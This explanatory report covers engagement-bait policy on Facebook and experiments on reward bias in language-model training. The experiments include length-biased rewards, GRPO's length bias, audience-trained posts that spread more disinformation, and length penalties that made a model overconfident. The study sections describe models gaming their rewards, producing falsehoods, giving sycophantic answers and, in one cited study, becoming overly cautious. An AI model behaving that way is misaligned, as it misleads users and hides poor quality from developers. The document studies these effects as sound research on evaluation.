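Facebook's quarterly list of its most-viewed American posts is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. The early lists embarrassed the company. In *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Stepanov (2021) acknowledged that Facebook's efforts against engagement bait needed to address more of it. Facebook was expanding its bait identifiers and testing ways to stop a friend's comment from pushing a stranger's post into someone's feed. Comment bait can spread this way because each person who answers may expose their friends to the post.

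A year later, *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* (Stepanov, 2022) reported that Facebook was demoting highly viral bait more strongly. Facebook had also introduced a rule to stop several posts identified as bait from appearing in a row, which means such posts could still reach people's feeds.

The Wall Street Journal reported that, by Facebook's internal measure, the top lists for the third quarter of 2022 contained no low-quality content. Allen of the Integrity Institute, who cites that reporting in *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, found little change. Most of the top posts and links still failed basic checks, such as those for anonymous accounts, copied content and distribution through a network of accounts. Pixel Envy calls the Journal's story a well-coordinated leak because it appeared at the same moment as Facebook's report.

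Both assessments could be right, because they measured different things. Allen's checks don't test for bait, so an original post asking for comments could pass them all if it came from a named page. Facebook's definition of low quality wasn't public, so nobody outside the company could repeat its test.

The lists are also a poor sample of the feed. The Journal reported that low-quality content remained in the top 100 and top 500. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* for early 2026 attributes about 0.3 percent of views in the American feed to the top 20 domains. A platform could clean up twenty links by hand without improving the rest of the feed.

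Allen also found publishers succeeding with posts that even a perfect bait classifier would not have demoted, because they contained no bait. Insider, a news site, had ten of the top 20 links that quarter, none of which contained original reporting. It shared its articles through 20 Facebook pages, one of which posted the same article 14 times.

Facebook phased in its penalties for Pages over several weeks. To measure their effect properly, it could have delayed them for a random set of Pages and compared what those Pages posted with what penalized Pages posted. That would have shown whether publishers stopped baiting, reworded their requests or switched to something else.

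### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Caitlin Petre, a media scholar at Rutgers University, objects that platforms decide for themselves which tactics are legitimate. She calls this "platform paternalism" in an interview in AdExchanger's *Why Google, Facebook And Instagram Are Being Hypocritical*. Companies describe the tactics they approve of as "organic" or "authentic" and treat people who use other tactics as cheats, although the tactics they approve of keep changing.

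Petre's best example is from 2017. In May, Facebook told publishers to replace clickbait headlines with calls to action. In December, it began demoting posts for engagement bait, which included some calls to action. A publisher that had taken the May advice too far could then have its posts demoted.

Petre goes a little too far in calling these the same tactic. "Read our guide to the new tax rules" and "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" are both calls to action, but only the second asks for what the ranking counts. Many requests fall in between, such as "Tell us what you think", and are harder to classify because the publisher may sincerely want an answer and also want the reach.

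Petre also argues that these definitions benefit the companies financially, because creators who lose free reach may pay for advertising instead. That motive is plausible, but a company that depends on advertising also has a legitimate reason to remove posts that annoy its users. Facebook said people had told it they disliked engagement bait, but it didn't publish the survey. Comparing how Facebook treats the same plea for engagement in a free post and a paid one would provide some evidence of its motive.

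The stronger complaint is that platforms chose to reward replies, but treat replies obtained by asking as illegitimate and usually don't object to those obtained by insulting someone. Explicit requests are easier for a classifier to recognise, which is a practical reason to start with them, but picking fights may do more harm.

Companies could fix some of these problems by giving notice before a rule changes, as Facebook did for its penalties on Pages, and by telling creators when a post has been demoted and letting them appeal. They could also give users more choice. Meta already personalises the demotion of some content, such as profanity, so that people who don't mind it see more of it, but its engagement bait rule applies to everyone, including people who enjoy answering posts that ask for their star sign.

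## Training experiments with length-biased and engagement-based rewards

A language model in training can get thousands of scores in a day, while a creator may need months to learn what a feed rewards. The training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of output that scored well. Researchers can also train the same model several times with different rewards, so they can attribute consistent differences between the results to the reward.

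### Training a model against a reward model

Training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of batches. A model trained this way can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the algorithm also penalises distance from the starting model:

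training goal = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If training fully achieves this goal, the chance of each answer to a prompt is proportional to

its starting chance × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a model gives a brief answer 80 percent of the time and a long one 20 percent of the time. The two are equally good, but the reward model gives the long one an extra point. With β = 0.5, the trained model gives the long answer 65 percent of the time, and with β = 0.25, 93 percent. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, even though it doesn't change which answer scores higher.

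### How much of the reward came from length

By 2023 it was well known that this kind of training made answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward was due to length. (This is not the Singhal who studied document length in search.) They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and artificial preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

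They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band can't come from a large change in length. They also trained models with no reward model at all, using a score that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

If the target is 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. The table's last two columns show how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

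| Data | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins, normal reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure is unreliable because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty on distance from the starting model, the figure was 15 percent. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

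The length-only result is the more surprising one, and longer answers alone don't explain it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the distance penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model learned to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

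The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer and shorter answers were equally likely to win, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model then agreed with people's choices only 52.6 percent of the time, down from 61.5 percent and barely better than chance. Another change to the reward model cut the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

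### Do newer chatbots still say too much?

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some were vague or meaningless, such as "help" or a row of punctuation marks, where the model should just ask what the user wants. The others asked for a single fact or one line of code. The benchmark, YapBench, scores each reply by its excess length in characters:

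YapScore = the larger of 0 and (length of the reply − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest sufficient answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", which has 8 characters. A 208-character reply that also explains why the capital isn't Sydney scores 200, the number of extra characters. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores on the three kinds of prompt.

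The models' median excess lengths differed by about a factor of ten. Some models added text when a prompt was unclear, and some surrounded a single command with headings and explanation. The range suggests that training on preferences does not have to cause over-answering.

The benchmark doesn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show that reward models caused the excess length. Its paper cites evidence that models also write more when they are uncertain. The YapScore deliberately leaves out correctness, so a short wrong answer such as "Sydney" would score a perfect 0. A developer who used it as a reward would need a separate check that the answers were right.

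### A training formula that favours long mistakes

Training can favour length even when the reward ignores it. For mathematics, developers often give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward model. A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

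push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

A positive push makes a token more likely and a negative push makes it less likely. Here is a group of four answers, two of them correct:

| Answer | Reward | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
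| Wrong and long | 0 | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Each token in the long mistake gets a quarter of the penalty that each token in the short one gets. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more strongly, so wrong answers can grow longer over time. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which used tokens more efficiently. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the correction changes how the formula accounts for length, so rambling no longer dilutes the penalty for a mistake. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. For example, if 15 of 16 answers are correct, the one mistake gets an advantage of −3.9 with the division and −1 without it.

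*RL in Name Only?* (2025) used a simpler training method and similarly found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained only on correct ones. But the length effect doesn't explain everything about training on mistakes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared how right and wrong answers contributed to performance, and the pattern held with the corrected formula.

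Some growth in length is useful, because models often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer. *What Broke & Why* recommends the correction when length increases but accuracy doesn't. Tracking the length of right and wrong answers separately would be more informative, preferably on the same questions throughout, since hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

### Training models to win an audience

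In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the reward model with a simulated audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article, a model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty simulated users with different biographies, who each read both posts, described their reactions and picked one.

The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the post that most users chose. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the users said about the posts. El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the posts for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

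| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, imitation | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, imitation | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

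The paper's summary reports a 7.5 percent boost in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen trained with text feedback. This means that its posts won 57.5 percent of comparisons instead of 50 percent, and about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation. Llama also won more often after training, but its disinformation fell by up to 29 percent.

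The disinformation result also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described by age, education and income instead of by a biography. All four trained models again won more often, but disinformation rose in only one. In the paper's other two tasks, populist rhetoric in campaign messages and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. Exaggeration may be a more direct way to win in those tasks.

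The simulated users never saw the article, so they couldn't penalize a false detail unless it sounded wrong. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing. The untrained model gave no number, while the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died. Training may have made the posts more specific, which would give them more facts to get wrong even if the error rate per fact stayed the same. This could explain part of Qwen's result. Counting errors per factual claim would test this.

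Real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2 percent of the time, close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. But that test covered only sales, not the social media posts. Real users might know the facts, argue in the replies or stop following an account that makes things up. People checked GPT-4o's disinformation labels on only 20 posts and agreed with 18, too few to confirm rates of 2 to 5 percent.

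El and Zou measured disinformation three times for each trained model, but these repeats show how consistent GPT-4o's labels are, not how much the result would vary if they trained the model again. The experiment shows that rewarding audience approval can increase falsehoods even when models are told to stay truthful. How often this happens is uncertain, and the study didn't use a real feed's formula or real engagement.

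### Penalising length or separating it from quality

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract from the reward for each token. Singhal and colleagues tried this in all three of their settings. In two, training failed to raise the reward. In the third, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the penalised model to the normally trained one only 44 percent of the time.

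Rescaling the rewards by their recent average and spread worked better on WebGPT. It cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with no clear loss of quality, as the answers won 49 percent of comparisons with those from normal training. It worked less well on the other two datasets.

Another approach, a 2024 method called ODIN, separates length from quality by giving the reward model two outputs, or heads. One head learns the part of people's preferences that correlates with length, and the other, the quality head, learns the rest. Developers then train the language model using only the quality head, so they don't have to choose how many points to deduct for each token.

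Like the length corrections on leaderboards, this method can remove deserved credit. If the thorough answers in the preference data are nearly always long, the length head may capture thoroughness as well as length.

### When a length penalty makes a model less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens to the rest of a model's behaviour when developers remove one bias from its reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the score from a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty:

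reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The experiment included four training runs at each of three strengths of the length penalty (λ). At λ = 8, a 204-token answer loses 16.3 points and a 170-token answer loses 13.6. The tests were multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words (TriviaQA), stating how confident it was in each answer.

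| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. But at λ = 8 the model got far more trivia questions wrong while sounding slightly more certain. Neither change appeared when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused both.

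Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, with the pressure moving from length to confidence. Their explanation builds on *One Bias After Another*, which found that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that begin with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Such phrases lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. When training also penalizes length, deleting such a phrase reduces the penalty and raises the reward model's score.

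That is plausible, but it explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, since deleting a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The researchers didn't test whether the model relied more on sounding confident or refused more questions. The four runs at λ = 8 also varied a lot, with a confidence interval for trivia accuracy of 29 to 52 percent.

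The experiment also had little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and this reward model had already given verbose solutions lower scores in the mathematics tests described earlier. A penalty of λ = 4 roughly reversed the growth and did no statistically clear harm. Clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which shortened answers to well below their original length. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a heavy length penalty than against any penalty at all.

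But penalising length could also affect traits connected to it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour telling people what they want to hear, although in the training experiment the model's tendency to give in when challenged didn't change significantly.

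### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a model trained with it writes different answers, on which the correction may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or replaces one bias with another, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

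The proof uses an example with three features, which could be length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them up, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. The test answers are the same in every case, so the benchmark scores are also the same. The cases differ only in how the features correlate in the starting model's own answers.

Removing length from the reward changes the trained model's average confidence by

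−(correlation between length and confidence in the starting model) / β

and its average quality by the same formula, with quality in place of confidence. The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
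| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so removing the reward for length also removes some of the reward for good answers. The same correction helps in the first row, where the model's longer answers tend to be worse.

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall in the two middle cases. Lamparth and colleagues still count this as substitution because their definition covers any change in a bias that the correction didn't target. A correction that also happened to reduce a second bias could therefore get this negative label.

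The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the goal with the distance penalty, that rewards and features are bounded, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The test answers must also differ from what the starting model would write. If they came from the starting model and β were known, a developer could reweight them to estimate what training would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely wrote.

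The proof shows that these four cases can exist, not that they are equally common. A fixed test can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of choosing the best of several answers and 0.61 with the results of training. But adding more questions to the fixed test doesn't solve the problem, because the test still doesn't measure what the trained model writes.

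They also prove that measuring the answers written by models trained with the original and corrected rewards is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The hard part in practice is that the developer must list the relevant biases in advance and be able to measure true quality.

### What published methods had checked

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in this kind of training, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, including the method from *One Bias After Another*, which shares several authors with the review.

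Another twelve works found that the trained model had improved, but didn't check for a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the trained model's answers were truly better. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence. The review doesn't show that the methods failed, and some may work well.

In a retest of one published length correction, a standard check gave a misleading result. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what training compares, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger link with length than before the correction. When the corrected reward models chose among mathematics solutions, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

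### Testing a correction before relying on it

The most useful check is to train one model briefly with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare what they write. If training is too expensive, Lamparth and colleagues suggest using each reward to pick the best of many answers from the same model. Something other than the reward model should judge quality, and the comparison should cover at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

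The trivia result is a reason to include questions that the model must answer in its own words. A developer who rewards a model for audience approval should also check the facts in the trained model's output against the original source, since El and Zou's simulated users couldn't.

Developers should try several penalty strengths, including weak ones. If a weak penalty improves quality and a stronger one reduces it, the stronger one overcorrects. If even a weak penalty makes answers worse, the penalised feature was probably useful, and the developer needs better preference data rather than a smaller penalty. In the Llama experiment, the natural values to add would have been between 0 and 4.

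A correction can also change the spread of the reward scores. Halving every score doesn't change how answers rank, so ranking accuracy stays the same, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the long answer's share would fall from 65 percent to 40 percent. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction would show any change in spread.

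Because the theorem's outcomes depend on the starting model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two models from different families. Even then, a good result covers only the biases the test measured. They cite a study that applied a length penalty to three other models and found a different side effect, excessive caution about answering. A check limited to length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed it.
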